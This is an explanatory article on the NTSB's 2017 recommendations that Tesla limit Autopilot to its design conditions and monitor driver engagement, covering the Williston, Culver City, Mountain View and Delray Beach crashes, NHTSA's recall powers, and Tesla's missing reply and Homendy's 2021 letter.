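# NTSB criticism of Tesla's response to its Autopilot safety recommendations

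## What the two safety agencies can do, and what partial automation asks of a driver

In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their partly automated driving systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to check more reliably that drivers were paying attention. The other five replied but Tesla did not, and on October 25, 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to point this out. *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021), an Associated Press article, reports that Homendy also objected that Tesla was meanwhile letting customers test its "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads. Tesla said its systems assist a driver, who must pay attention and be ready to intervene at any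 time.

The NTSB could not order Tesla to do anything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, could, but it works under a different law and must meet a different test before it can act.

### What Level 2 leaves to the driver

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. This combination is Level 2, or partial automation, on the 0-to-5 scale defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road for hazards, notice when the automation has failed and take over. Full Self-Driving is also a Level 2 system, although it works on city streets.

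A driver using a Level 2 system still has much to do because the system misses some hazards, sometimes by design. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two crashes of Ford cars, gives an example. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or overpass for a stopped car, and sudden, needless braking endangers the traffic behind. But a driver who has repeatedly felt the car slow for moving traffic has little reason to expect the exception, and the owner's manual did not state it explicitly.

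The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a summary of its automation cases, describes the Level 2 driver as an automation monitor, a job people do badly. Research in many industries has found that people become less vigilant when they supervise a system that rarely fails, an effect usually called automation complacency. Drivers learn where the system needs no help, perhaps on a straight road with little traffic, and look away there, but sooner or later the system meets something it cannot handle. Some of this inattention is mind-wandering, and some is deliberate misuse, such as texting. Better instruction seems unlikely to fix the problem, since the NTSB did not find unfamiliarity with the system to be a factor in any of the Level 2 crashes it investigated.

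Studies of ordinary driving have also found that drivers using Level 2 systems do more things unrelated to driving, and take their eyes off the road for longer, than when they drive manually. In a survey of owners from three manufacturers, the share comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another, which suggests that design and marketing matter as well as human nature. There is little evidence of a safety gain that might offset these risks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, compared cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, and found that the Level 2 cars did not crash less. The comparison covered Nissans and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2019, so it applies only indirectly to Teslas or newer systems.

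An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to work, such as road type, speed, weather and light. Suppose a commuter turns on lane keeping on a motorway, where all traffic joins from ramps and moves in the same direction. She then exits onto a rural highway, where the painted lines are just as clear but a truck can turn across her lane from a side road. If the system cannot detect crossing traffic, she has left its operational design domain, and she may not notice any change in how the car drives.

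A carmaker can use software to limit where its partial automation works, or it can just state the limits in the owner's manual. Ford's hands-free mode engages only on mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, though its hands-on mode works on most roads with adequate lane markings. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla told owners to use Autopilot on limited-access roads but did not block it elsewhere.

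Driver engagement is how far the driver is watching the road and ready to act. Steering-torque monitoring, which measures the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, can register a driver as engaged even if they have one hand on the wheel and are reading a text message. The NTSB called this method "a poor surrogate" for engagement, because driving is mostly visual. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze is a better measure, though a phone held in line with the road can fool it too.

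### An investigator and a regulator

The NTSB dates from 1967. After a crash it gathers evidence, determines a probable cause (its formal finding of why the crash happened) and recommends changes to those who can make them. It does not assign fault or liability, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages. *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, its guidance to recipients, states, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment."

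NHTSA is part of the US Department of Transportation. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which bind every carmaker, and it investigates vehicles already on the road. It can order a recall if a vehicle doesn't meet a standard or has a safety defect, meaning one that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

The first ground is of little use for Autopilot and competing systems because, when the NTSB reported in March 2026, no federal performance standard covered Level 2 systems or the systems that monitor their drivers. The Transportation Department's automated-vehicle policy dealt only with Levels 3 to 5. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, counted several proposed NHTSA rules on automated vehicle technology and one final rule.

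Some of this is the ordinary pace of standard-setting. NHTSA usually waits until a technology is proven before requiring it. Electronic stability control began to appear on new cars in the 1990s, and the agency required it on all light vehicles from September 2011. Automatic emergency braking is following the same path. A 2024 NHTSA standard requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and most vehicles must comply by September 2029. But the technology for monitoring drivers is already fairly mature. The European Union has required distraction warning systems in new models since 2024.

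The second ground is a defect, which NHTSA can pursue whether or not a standard exists. The agency counts software, including later updates, as motor vehicle equipment. Its authority over defects led to Tesla's Autopilot recall in 2023.

### Why one crash drew two answers

In May 2016 a Tesla driver using Autopilot died near Williston, Florida, when his car struck a truck that was turning across the highway. NHTSA opened a defect investigation the next month and closed it in January 2017. It identified no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the car's emergency braking, and no incident in which either had failed to perform as designed. In September 2017 the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's operational design had contributed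 by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla's guidance warned against.

These findings are compatible because a system can work as designed and still contribute to a death. NHTSA was examining whether Tesla's systems worked as designed and how they compared with those of other makers. It surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found that none had designed emergency braking, through model year 2016, to stop for crossing traffic, so the Tesla was normal by that measure. The NTSB wanted to know why this crash happened and what might prevent the next one. It did not have to show a pattern of failures or a breach of any legal duty.

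The legal test for a recall, which NHTSA (2016) set out in an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies, is more demanding. First, there must be a defect, which can lie in the design. Courts have looked for a "significant number of failures", meaning more than a trivial number, and have weighed the failure rates of comparable parts and the severity of the harm. If the engineering cause is already known, NHTSA needs no record of failures. Second, the defect must pose an unreasonable risk, which depends on whether it is likely to play a role in a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. If the hazard is grave enough, a very small number is enough.

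This test still applies when drivers misuse a system. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that failures caused by owner abuse count if the abuse is reasonably foreseeable. The NHTSA bulletin applies the idea to automation. As an example, it states that a semi-autonomous system that lets the driver give up control "may also be an unreasonable risk to safety" if it does not adequately allow for the foreseeable case in which a distracted driver has to retake control.

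That is very close to what the NTSB would criticise in Autopilot a year later. It also means Tesla's usual reply, that drivers must pay attention, does not settle the legal question, because a maker may have to design for foreseeable inattention.

NHTSA published the bulletin in September 2016, four months before it closed the Williston investigation. The investigation covered how drivers interact with Autopilot, so the agency had not overlooked the issue. The difference between the two tests therefore explains only part of the split. The rest seems to reflect NHTSA's judgment of the evidence it then had and of how far to press a theory it had so far put only in guidance. The bulletin does not have the force of law, and its use of "may" left the agency free to decide either way.

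### The life of a recommendation

The NTSB issues each recommendation as a numbered item in a letter. In H-17-41, the recommendation that carmakers confine Level 2 systems to suitable conditions, H stands for highway and 17 for 2017. The NTSB asks the recipient to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and describe what it has done or plans to do. After that, the NTSB expects an update at least once a year.

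A section of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond formally to an NTSB recommendation within 90 days, say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. The section puts no such duty on manufacturers. It also requires the NTSB to publish recommendations and responses in a free online database, so a company that ignores a recommendation risks mainly embarrassment.

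The NTSB's (2026) letter to Ford's chief executive on April 14, 2026 shows the current procedure. The NTSB made two recommendations, H-26-5 and H-26-6, and included its usual request for a reply within 90 days. It warned that the public can view all correspondence and that it will treat any reply marked confidential or privileged as nonresponsive. If Ford's letterhead or e-mail automatically adds a confidentiality notice, Ford should state that the NTSB may release the reply. The companion letters to the Transportation Department and NHTSA contain no such warning. NHTSA's practice differs in its own defect investigations, where companies often ask it to keep material secret. Krisher noted that Tesla had made that request for an entire submission about Autopilot in October 2021.

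Once a reply arrives, NTSB staff evaluate it and the board members approve a classification for the recommendation. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines all the classifications, and the most relevant ones are listed below.

| Label | When the NTSB uses it |
|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | Automatically, when it issues the recommendation |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans action that would comply once complete |
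| Open—Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans a different route to the same goal |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or proposes an alternative the board rejects, or the board thinks action is too slow |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient has finished the work, and it complies |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient refuses, and the board accepts its reasons |
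| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees, and the board sees no point in further correspondence |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | No reply ever came |
| Closed—Superseded | A newer recommendation takes over the necessary elements |

A closed recommendation has not necessarily been carried out. In 2017, the NTSB issued H-17-37, which asked the Transportation Department to define the data that investigators need after a crash involving automation. The NTSB marked it Open—Unacceptable Response in 2020 for lack of action. In 2026, it closed the recommendation as unacceptable and superseded, and replaced it with a new request to NHTSA. Open recommendations are not unusual, since closing one usually takes several years. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page lists 67 acceptable closures and 9 unacceptable ones in 2025. That is a good ratio, but it excludes recommendations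 that are still open.

The NTSB came to classify Tesla's two recommendations as "Open—Unacceptable Response." That label covers both reasoned refusals and simple delays, so a reader has to check the correspondence to learn which applied. The NTSB does not always use it when a recipient fails to reply. In 2020, it asked SAE International to help develop standards for driver monitoring. SAE never replied, and the NTSB left that recommendation at "Open—Await Response" until 2026, when it closed the recommendation under the label for no response received.

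## The crashes and the recommendations, 2016–2020

### Williston, Florida, May 2016

On the clear afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was traveling east on US Highway 27A near Williston at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, when an oncoming tractor-trailer turned left across its path. The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed underneath, losing its roof, and continued for about 910 feet. The car's driver died and the truck driver was unhurt. The NTSB did not name the car's driver, but the trade magazine Automotive Fleet identified him as Joshua Brown, 40, of Canton, Ohio.

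Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Brown's 41-minute trip. In those 37 minutes, the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. It displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and sounded a chime six times, but he always responded before the second, louder chime. His last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. Neither he nor the car braked or steered away.

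Both drivers had time to prevent the crash. A rise in the road limited their view of each other to about 1,132 feet. A car at 74 mph covers about 109 feet a second, so the NTSB calculated that each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other and respond. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed the agency's inquiry, estimated that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds.

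The truck driver had a duty to yield, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to do so. A witness travelling behind him saw the Tesla come over the rise before the truck began its turn, and thought the car would need to slow down. The truck driver's blood contained THC, the main psychoactive compound in marijuana, but the NTSB could not determine whether he was impaired. He refused to be interviewed, so nobody knows why he turned when he did.

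There is no direct evidence of what Brown was doing either. His phone records show no call or text near the time of the crash, but his phone and one of his laptops were too damaged for a conclusive examination. The NTSB inferred that he relied too much on Autopilot because he drove for long stretches with his hands off the wheel and used the system on roads Tesla did not intend it for. That inference seems reasonable, since he did not react to a large truck in plain view, but it does not establish what he was paying attention to.

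### Two arguments, two recommendations

The case for H-17-41, the recommendation to confine Level 2 systems to suitable conditions, begins with what the car could detect. Tesla had designed its automatic braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the car would brake only if the camera and radar both registered an obstacle. NHTSA explained that the camera system classified vehicles by comparing them with a large set of rear-end images, while the radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. The side of a trailer crossing the road fitted neither pattern, and the car's data contain no sign that it detected the truck.

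This weakness matters much less on a road without crossing traffic, so Tesla's manual described Autosteer as intended for freeways and highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". US-27A has four lanes and a median, but it also has intersections and private driveways.

Tesla's software already classified roads using GPS, commercial map data and the camera's reading of speed signs. US-27A counted as a "preferred" road, where a driver could set the cruise speed as high as 90 mph. Earlier in the trip, Brown had used Autopilot on a two-lane road with no central divider. The software classed that road as "non-preferred" and capped his speed at 5 mph over the limit. Tesla was therefore using road type to limit Autopilot's speed, but not to decide whether a driver could turn it on. The NTSB concluded that the risk of misuse would remain until systems automatically restricted their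 own operation. In H-17-41, it asked carmakers to build in safeguards that limit automated control systems to the conditions they were designed for.

Tesla had not clearly defined where Autosteer should be used. In a concurring statement joined by the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, NTSB member Christopher Hart pointed out that Tesla's manual also described Autosteer as suitable for "highways and limited access roads", and US-27A is arguably a highway. Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, which also describes US-27A. H-17-41 leaves the manufacturer to define the suitable conditions, so a company could in principle comply by defining them broadly.

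Hart thought the ambiguity was a reason to put the limit in software. He argued that very few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget it or may test how far they can push an impressive system. He added that the name "Autopilot" could lead ordinary drivers to think they don't need to pay attention, whereas airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when their autopilot is on.

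The separate argument for H-17-42, the recommendation on driver engagement, is that people supervise automation badly, so the car has to check on them. Tesla's cars did this by measuring torque on the steering wheel. The weight of a resting hand was enough to register, but it does not show where the driver is looking.

The NTSB also objected to how long the car waited before warning a driver whose hands were off the wheel. Above 45 mph, Brown's car gave its first warning after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, depending on conditions. At lower speeds it usually gave no warning. At one point the car went nearly six minutes without detecting his hands. A United Nations regulation due to take effect in early 2018 would require lane-keeping systems to warn after 15 seconds and deactivate after a minute.

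In H-17-42, the NTSB asked carmakers to develop more effective ways to sense how engaged the driver is and to alert the driver when engagement is lacking while the automation is on. It did not prescribe a technology, but it mentioned Cadillac's Super Cruise, which used a small infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's head position, so an alternative to measuring steering-wheel torque was already close to the market.

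The NTSB addressed both recommendations to Tesla and to the US arms of BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo. Audi, BMW, Infiniti, Mercedes and Volvo, like Tesla, had models that relied on steering torque sensors. In a companion recommendation, H-17-38, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had limited where their systems work.

### Tesla's update and NHTSA's inquiry

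Tesla changed Autopilot before either agency had finished its work. On September 23, 2016, it sent version 8 of the software to its whole fleet. On preferred roads at more than 45 mph, the first hands-off warning now came after three minutes if the Tesla was following another vehicle and after two minutes if it was not. Between 8 and 45 mph, it came after ten minutes.

Tesla also added what it called a "three strikes and you're out" rule, which disabled Autosteer after three warnings. The NTSB gave two versions of how long this lasted: an hour or until the driver restarted the car, and the remainder of the trip. Under either version, Brown, who received six chimes, would probably have lost the use of Autosteer. The update partly met what H-17-42 would later ask for, though the system still inferred attention from torque. It did little to meet H-17-41, because a driver could still use Autopilot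 on any road with adequate lane markings, although road type now affected the timing of the warnings.

NHTSA's inquiry, PE 16-007, covered 43,781 Model S and Model X cars. The agency closed it on January 19, 2017, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, without identifying a defect. Its reasoning on emergency braking drew on track tests of a Model S and a Mercedes C300, both of which avoided a collision in most of the rear-end scenarios. Neither car responded effectively to a target crossing its path, which matched what other manufacturers had told the agency about their own systems.

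Since foreseeable driver misuse can count as a defect, NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain which kinds it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep, or use Autopilot outside its preferred environment. NHTSA found that Tesla had tested solutions and built them into the product, and that Tesla's actions appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk. The protections NHTSA listed included the manual, an agreement drivers had to accept before first using Autosteer, a reminder each time they turned it on, the hands-off warnings and the new lockout.

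NHTSA also looked at other Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed during Autopilot use or within 15 seconds of it. Most developed in less than three or four seconds. The agency described distractions of more than seven seconds, such as the one that seems to have occurred at Williston, as "uncommon, but foreseeable".

This part of the inquiry seems weak. NHTSA noted that some crashes had happened in places unsuited to partial automation, such as city traffic, construction zones and intersections, and that Autopilot would work on any type of road. Its list of design factors for Level 2 systems included restricting them on roads outside their intended use, but it did not explain why warnings were an adequate substitute for a restriction. It also could not have known much about how well the lockout worked, because Tesla had introduced it less than four months earlier.

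The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), a response to a proposal on automated driving, later restated the board's conclusion that NHTSA had not thoroughly investigated how much drivers misused Autopilot, what would happen if they kept using it outside its intended conditions, or whether the monitoring kept them engaged. However, NHTSA had left itself room to return to the subject, writing that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

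NHTSA also reported that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. Quality Control Systems Corp. obtained data through a lawsuit and analyzed it in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The paper attributed the fall to missing mileage records and found that the rate rose by 59% among the 5,714 cars with complete data.

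### Culver City, California, January 2018

The car in the next crash had the updated warnings and was on a road that Tesla considered suitable for Autopilot. On January 22, 2018, the car, a 2014 Model S, was following a large SUV or pickup in heavy traffic in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City. A fire truck with its emergency lights on was parked diagonally across the lane ahead while its crew attended an earlier collision. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front of the Tesla moved right to go around the fire truck.

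Autopilot no longer had a vehicle to follow, so it sped up toward the 80 mph cruise speed the driver had set. The car accelerated from 21 to 31 mph and hit the back of the fire truck. A collision warning sounded 0.49 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking did not activate. The driver reported no injuries, and the fire truck was empty.

The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) records hands-off driving much like Brown's. Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands for 78 seconds. In the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, it detected no hands but gave no warning because it had slowed to below 25 mph, where version 8 allowed ten minutes without hands detected. The lockout did not take effect either, even though the driver had received four visual alerts and one chime in the last 14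 minutes.

The driver said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with his hand resting on his knee and touching the wheel. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone or other device. In neither account was he watching the road. If his account is right, torque sensing can also miss a hand that is on the wheel.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond to the fire truck, due to inattention and overreliance on the automation. Its probable cause finding also included Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving, and his use of Autopilot in ways that Tesla had warned against. The crash is relevant to H-17-42. If Tesla had implemented H-17-41 by limiting Autopilot to divided highways, it would have made no difference, since the crash happened on a divided highway.

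Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla responded that it had since adjusted the intervals between warnings. The version in use by August 2019 would warn after two minutes at speeds below 25 mph, which might have alerted this driver. Tesla also said its quarterly data showed that drivers were safer with Autopilot than without assistance. That comparison is hard to interpret because Tesla recommended Autopilot for highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

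### Mountain View, California, March 2018

In the first two crashes, Autopilot had failed to stop for something in its way, but at Mountain View it steered the car into danger. Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving a 2017 Model X south on US Highway 101 on the morning of March 23, 2018. *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018), an article by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that he had been using Autopilot continuously for almost 19 minutes.

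The car moved out of its lane where an exit ramp split off to the left, and entered the gore, the paved wedge between the ramp and the main road. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph and collided with two other cars. Its battery caught fire. Bystanders pulled Huang out, but he died in hospital.

A crash attenuator, which absorbs the energy of an impact, covered the end of the barrier, but an earlier crash had wrecked it. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the highway patrol had not reported the damage and the state transportation department was slow to make such repairs. Both failures contributed to the severity of Huang's injuries.

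The NTSB's probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of its limitations, and that Huang did not respond. It attributed his lack of response to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement as a contributing factor, which makes Mountain View the clearest case for H-17-42. H-17-41 is less relevant, at least as a limit on road type, because US-101 was a highway with ramps at that point.

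The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Autopilot had steered Huang's car left towards the same area days earlier, and that he had caught it in time. He had told relatives that this had happened there more than once. Tesla, which the NTSB removed as a party to the investigation in April 2018, argued that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not watching the road. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the NTSB's objection that the car's monitoring made such inattention easier. Huang's history also suggests that telling drivers about a system's limits is not enough, since he had experienced this one himself and still looked away.

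In addition to criticising Tesla, the NTSB called on Apple and other phone makers to do more to prevent distraction, and criticised federal regulators for having guidelines on automated driving but no firm rules, according to Beene and Levin's (2020) report on its hearing into the crash.

### Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019

Almost three years after the Williston crash, another Tesla drove under a truck. At 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, Jeremy Banner, 50, was driving a 2018 Model 3 south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach. A tractor-trailer leaving a farm's driveway slowed for a stop sign but did not fully stop, then pulled out across the highway at about 11 mph. Banner did not brake or steer away, and the Tesla struck the trailer at 69 mph. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him, and the car coasted for another 1,680 feet.

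The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives nearly the same probable cause for the Delray Beach crash as the agency had given for Williston: the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. At Williston, the NTSB had also criticised a design that permitted prolonged disengagement and use against the maker's guidance. At Delray Beach, it again cited a design that permitted disengagement, but it added two contributing factors: Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify such limits. These additions correspond to recommendations H-17-41 and H-17-38, which the NTSB had issued about 18 months before Banner died.

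Tesla disputed the premise of recommendation H-17-41. It told the NTSB that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. The NTSB replied that the SAE standard treats a Level 2 system's domain as limited. Tesla's argument is coherent about who is in charge of the car, but it makes safety depend on drivers judging the system's limits correctly, and two men had by then died on roads with crossing traffic.

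### How much the two safeguards might have prevented

If Tesla had used a software limit of the kind H-17-41 describes to restrict Autopilot to limited-access roads, the two Florida crashes would probably not have happened as they did. Brown and Banner would have had to steer themselves, which would have given them more reason to look ahead. They might still have been distracted, and both truck drivers would still have failed to yield. Autopilot would still have been available in both California crashes under the same limit.

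Better driver monitoring is relevant to all four crashes, but its benefit is less certain. It would have had to get the driver to look back at the road before the danger appeared, and the time available varied widely. Brown had at least seven seconds. The driver in Culver City had three or four after the vehicle ahead moved aside, although the NTSB thought an attentive driver could have avoided the fire truck or at least hit it less hard. Huang had corrected the same fault before, so he would very likely have survived had he been paying attention.

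On February 25, 2020, the NTSB held its hearing on the Mountain View crash, for which it had also reviewed the other three crashes. By then, Tesla had left both recommendations unanswered for more than two years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says* reports that the board repeated both recommendations and found that further misuse of Autopilot and a continuing risk of crashes were to be expected unless Tesla improved its monitoring of drivers.

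## Tesla's missing reply and the October 2021 letter

On September 12, 2017, the day the NTSB presented its findings on the Williston crash, Tesla said it would evaluate the board's recommendations. Fortune's *Tesla's Autopilot Played a 'Major Role' in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017) reports that the company also said Autopilot "significantly increases safety" and promised to keep telling customers that it was not fully self-driving. The NTSB issued H-17-41 and H-17-42 on September 28 and allows 90 days for a reply, so Tesla's was due in late December. Tesla sent no formal reply by then or in the next four years.

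### What the other five carmakers promised

Hawkins (2021) reported in *Tesla keeps ignoring the government's requests to fix Autopilot* that Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo all replied within the 90 days. According to the NTSB's Culver City report, they responded to H-17-42 by explaining their existing systems and their efforts to reduce misuse and keep drivers engaged, and said they were considering better ways to monitor drivers. The NTSB classified both recommendations as "Open—Acceptable Response" for all five.

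That label is a modest achievement because it requires only an adequate plan, and both recommendations were still open for the five automakers in February 2021, more than three years later. Tesla could probably have received the same label for H-17-42 just by describing the changes it was already making to its warnings. H-17-41 would have been harder because Tesla disagreed with it, but the company could have asked the NTSB to reconsider.

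The NTSB was slow to rate Tesla's response unacceptable. In August 2019, it still listed H-17-42 as "Open—Await Response" for the company. By February 2021, it had changed Tesla's status to "Open—Unacceptable Response" on both recommendations.

### The break over the Mountain View investigation

In April 2018, Tesla and the NTSB argued publicly over Tesla's "party status" in the Mountain View investigation, but that dispute cannot explain why Tesla missed a deadline more than three months earlier. A party helps the investigators and can exchange information with them more easily. In return, it agrees not to release investigative information or comment on the findings without consulting the NTSB first.

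On March 27, four days after Walter Huang's crash, Tesla said it did not plan to share more details until the investigation was over. Three days later, it announced that Autopilot had been on, that Huang had received several warnings earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands in the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB said it was "unhappy" with the release, though it also called Tesla "extremely cooperative" in helping with vehicle data. Musk replied that Tesla would always release critical safety data immediately (Cook, 2018, *NTSB 'unhappy' with Tesla over crash disclosures*).

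Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, described what followed in a letter to Musk (NTSB, 2018). On April 6, Sumwalt explained the rules to Musk by phone and warned that the NTSB typically revokes party status when a company breaks them. Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. On or about April 10, Tesla issued another statement without consulting the NTSB, and Sumwalt considered it incomplete and speculative about the cause. He told Musk on April 11 that Tesla was no longer a party.

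Tesla said it chose to withdraw on Tuesday, April 10, so that it could correct misleading claims about Autopilot. In the statement, which *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) printed in full, the company accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety, and of leaking partial information to the media while trying to stop Tesla from giving all the facts. It also said it would complain to Congress.

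Both sides agree that the NTSB warned Tesla and that Tesla published anyway, but they dispute who ended the arrangement. Tesla did not say in its statement whether it had told the NTSB before the April 11 phone call that it was withdrawing.

Tesla also asked why the NTSB was focusing on "the safest cars in America". It cited one death per 320 million miles in cars with Autopilot hardware, against one per 86 million miles for all US vehicles. But the Tesla figure includes miles driven with Autopilot off, and the comparison is between fairly new cars and vehicles of every age. Tesla had more reason to complain about being singled out, since all four of the Level 2 crashes the NTSB had investigated by early 2021 involved its cars. However, the NTSB had sent its recommendations to six carmakers, and it later investigated Ford as well.

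Tesla also continued to deal with the NTSB's investigators after the break, while it left the recommendations unanswered. Sumwalt wrote that the NTSB looked forward to working with Tesla on two other investigations, including the one in Culver City, for which Tesla later provided data from the car.

### FSD Beta on public roads

In late 2020 Tesla began letting a small group of customers test FSD Beta, which it designed for city streets. Tesla intended Autopilot, the system the NTSB had investigated, for highways and limited-access roads. The four crashes in those investigations all happened between 2016 and 2019, so the agency had no findings on how well FSD Beta drove. But FSD Beta was also a Level 2 system, so drivers had to monitor it as they did Autopilot, in places with more to watch for.

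In its February 1, 2021, comments on NHTSA's planned framework for Level 3 to 5 automation, the NTSB (2021) argued that Tesla was testing "a highly automated AV technology" on public roads with limited oversight or reporting requirements. Tesla's disclaimer that drivers must actively supervise the car did not reassure the NTSB. The comments mostly criticized NHTSA, whose "hands-off approach" the NTSB considered a potential risk to other road users.

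In the same passage, the NTSB called FSD Beta a version of a Level 2 system. The NTSB had asked NHTSA to require safety reports from companies that test automated driving systems, a term that covers only Levels 3 to 5. A company that classes its software as Level 2 could therefore fall outside such a rule, even if it tests that software on city streets. The NTSB argued that the levels may not reflect how people use these systems, and that federal policy should apply to all of them.

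NHTSA had told the NTSB that it had no plans to develop a way to verify limits on Level 2 systems. It would instead use its enforcement powers if it found incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". The NTSB called this approach misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur. The approach would also have missed the Williston crash, in which Autopilot performed as designed.

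Homendy, who had succeeded Sumwalt, raised the issue with Tesla directly. In September 2021 she said the company should fix "basic safety issues" before giving FSD Beta to more people (Loveday, 2021, *NTSB Chief Says Tesla Should Focus On 'Basic Safety Issues'*). She also called the name Full Self-Driving "misleading and irresponsible".

Tesla went ahead in early October, releasing a menu option that let owners request the software. NHTSA (2021) asked the company about the option in a letter on October 12. McFarland, in *Tesla fan attacks on government's new safety advisor are 'calculated'*, reported that the expansion that month covered roughly 1,000 owners and that Tesla had spoken of going further. On October 24, Tesla withdrew a new version less than a day after releasing it because users complained of false collision warnings, Insurance Journal reported. Homendy sent her letter the next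 day.

### What Homendy's letter argued

Homendy reminded Musk of the two recommendations from 2017 and wrote that Tesla was "the only manufacturer that did not officially respond to us". She also discussed the crashes since Williston. Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?* reports that she pointed to one nearly identical to Williston, which must be the Delray Beach crash.

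IndustryWeek (2021) reports that the letter also described the fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, as happening on a road Autopilot was not meant for. That description is hard to reconcile with the location, a highway with ramps, though the crash does support the NTSB's objection about driver monitoring. Homendy concluded that the potential for misuse "requires a system design change to ensure safety".

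Homendy also criticized Tesla for letting more drivers request FSD Beta without first addressing "the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes. She argued that this undercut Musk's statement that safety was always the primary design requirement for a Tesla. Krisher reports that the NTSB had investigated the three crashes, so the shortcomings were in Autopilot.

Letting drivers use FSD Beta on city streets did not in itself go against H-17-41, because Tesla had designed it for those streets. But the concern behind H-17-42 applies directly to FSD Beta. If a car cannot tell that its driver has stopped watching the highway, it is reasonable to want that fixed before similar software takes drivers past pedestrians and through intersections.

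Homendy ended the letter by inviting Musk to "complete action on the safety recommendations" if he was serious about safety. She set no new conditions and could not threaten a penalty, because the NTSB has no power to impose one.

The claim in Hawkins's headline that Tesla ignored the requests is only partly fair. Tesla did not formally reply to either recommendation. On H-17-41, it also did not make the kind of design change the NTSB wanted, and drivers could still turn on Autopilot outside its intended conditions. On H-17-42, Tesla did make its hands-off warnings more frequent, but the NTSB considered any system based on steering torque inadequate.

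### Tesla's defence and the NTSB's answers

Tesla's main argument is that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for it and so decides where to use the automation. Tesla had already made this argument to the NTSB, so the agency knew the company's position on H-17-41 even without a formal reply. The argument has some merit, because a driver can see traffic and weather that a map-based limit may not take into account. A strict limit would also stop attentive drivers from using Autopilot on other roads where it works well. The NTSB studies crashes, so its investigations do not measure that drawback.

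Homendy rejected the argument because the NTSB had found that the lack of limits contributed to crashes. Hers seems the better argument on prevention, since a driver can be fully responsible for a crash that a software limit would have prevented.

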